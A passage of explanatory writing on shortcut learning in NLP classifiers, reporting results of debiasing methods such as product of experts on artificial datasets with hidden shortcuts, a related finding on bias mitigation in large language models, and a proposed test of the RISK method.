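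Removing the only shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model learns the task either. When Ravichander and colleagues left out the hidden shortcut, the product of experts improved accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7% to 95.2%. On divisibility and common sense, every method stayed close to 50%, the score for guessing. Debiasing helped when the model could learn the task but had relied on an easier shortcut.

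These datasets are artificial, and their hidden shortcuts may be unusually strong and easy to learn. The results therefore show that this can happen, but not how often it does in data such as MNLI. Ravichander and colleagues found the same pattern with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found a parallel in large language models. Across four mitigation methods and ten models, reducing one social bias, such as gender bias, often changed others, sometimes for the worse.

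The six datasets would be a good test of RISK, which is meant to remove shortcuts without anyone identifying them first. If it works as Wu and Gui describe, it should reduce reliance on both planted shortcuts at once. The test could also vary how many examples contain each shortcut, because the geometry predicts that RISK will keep the common ones.
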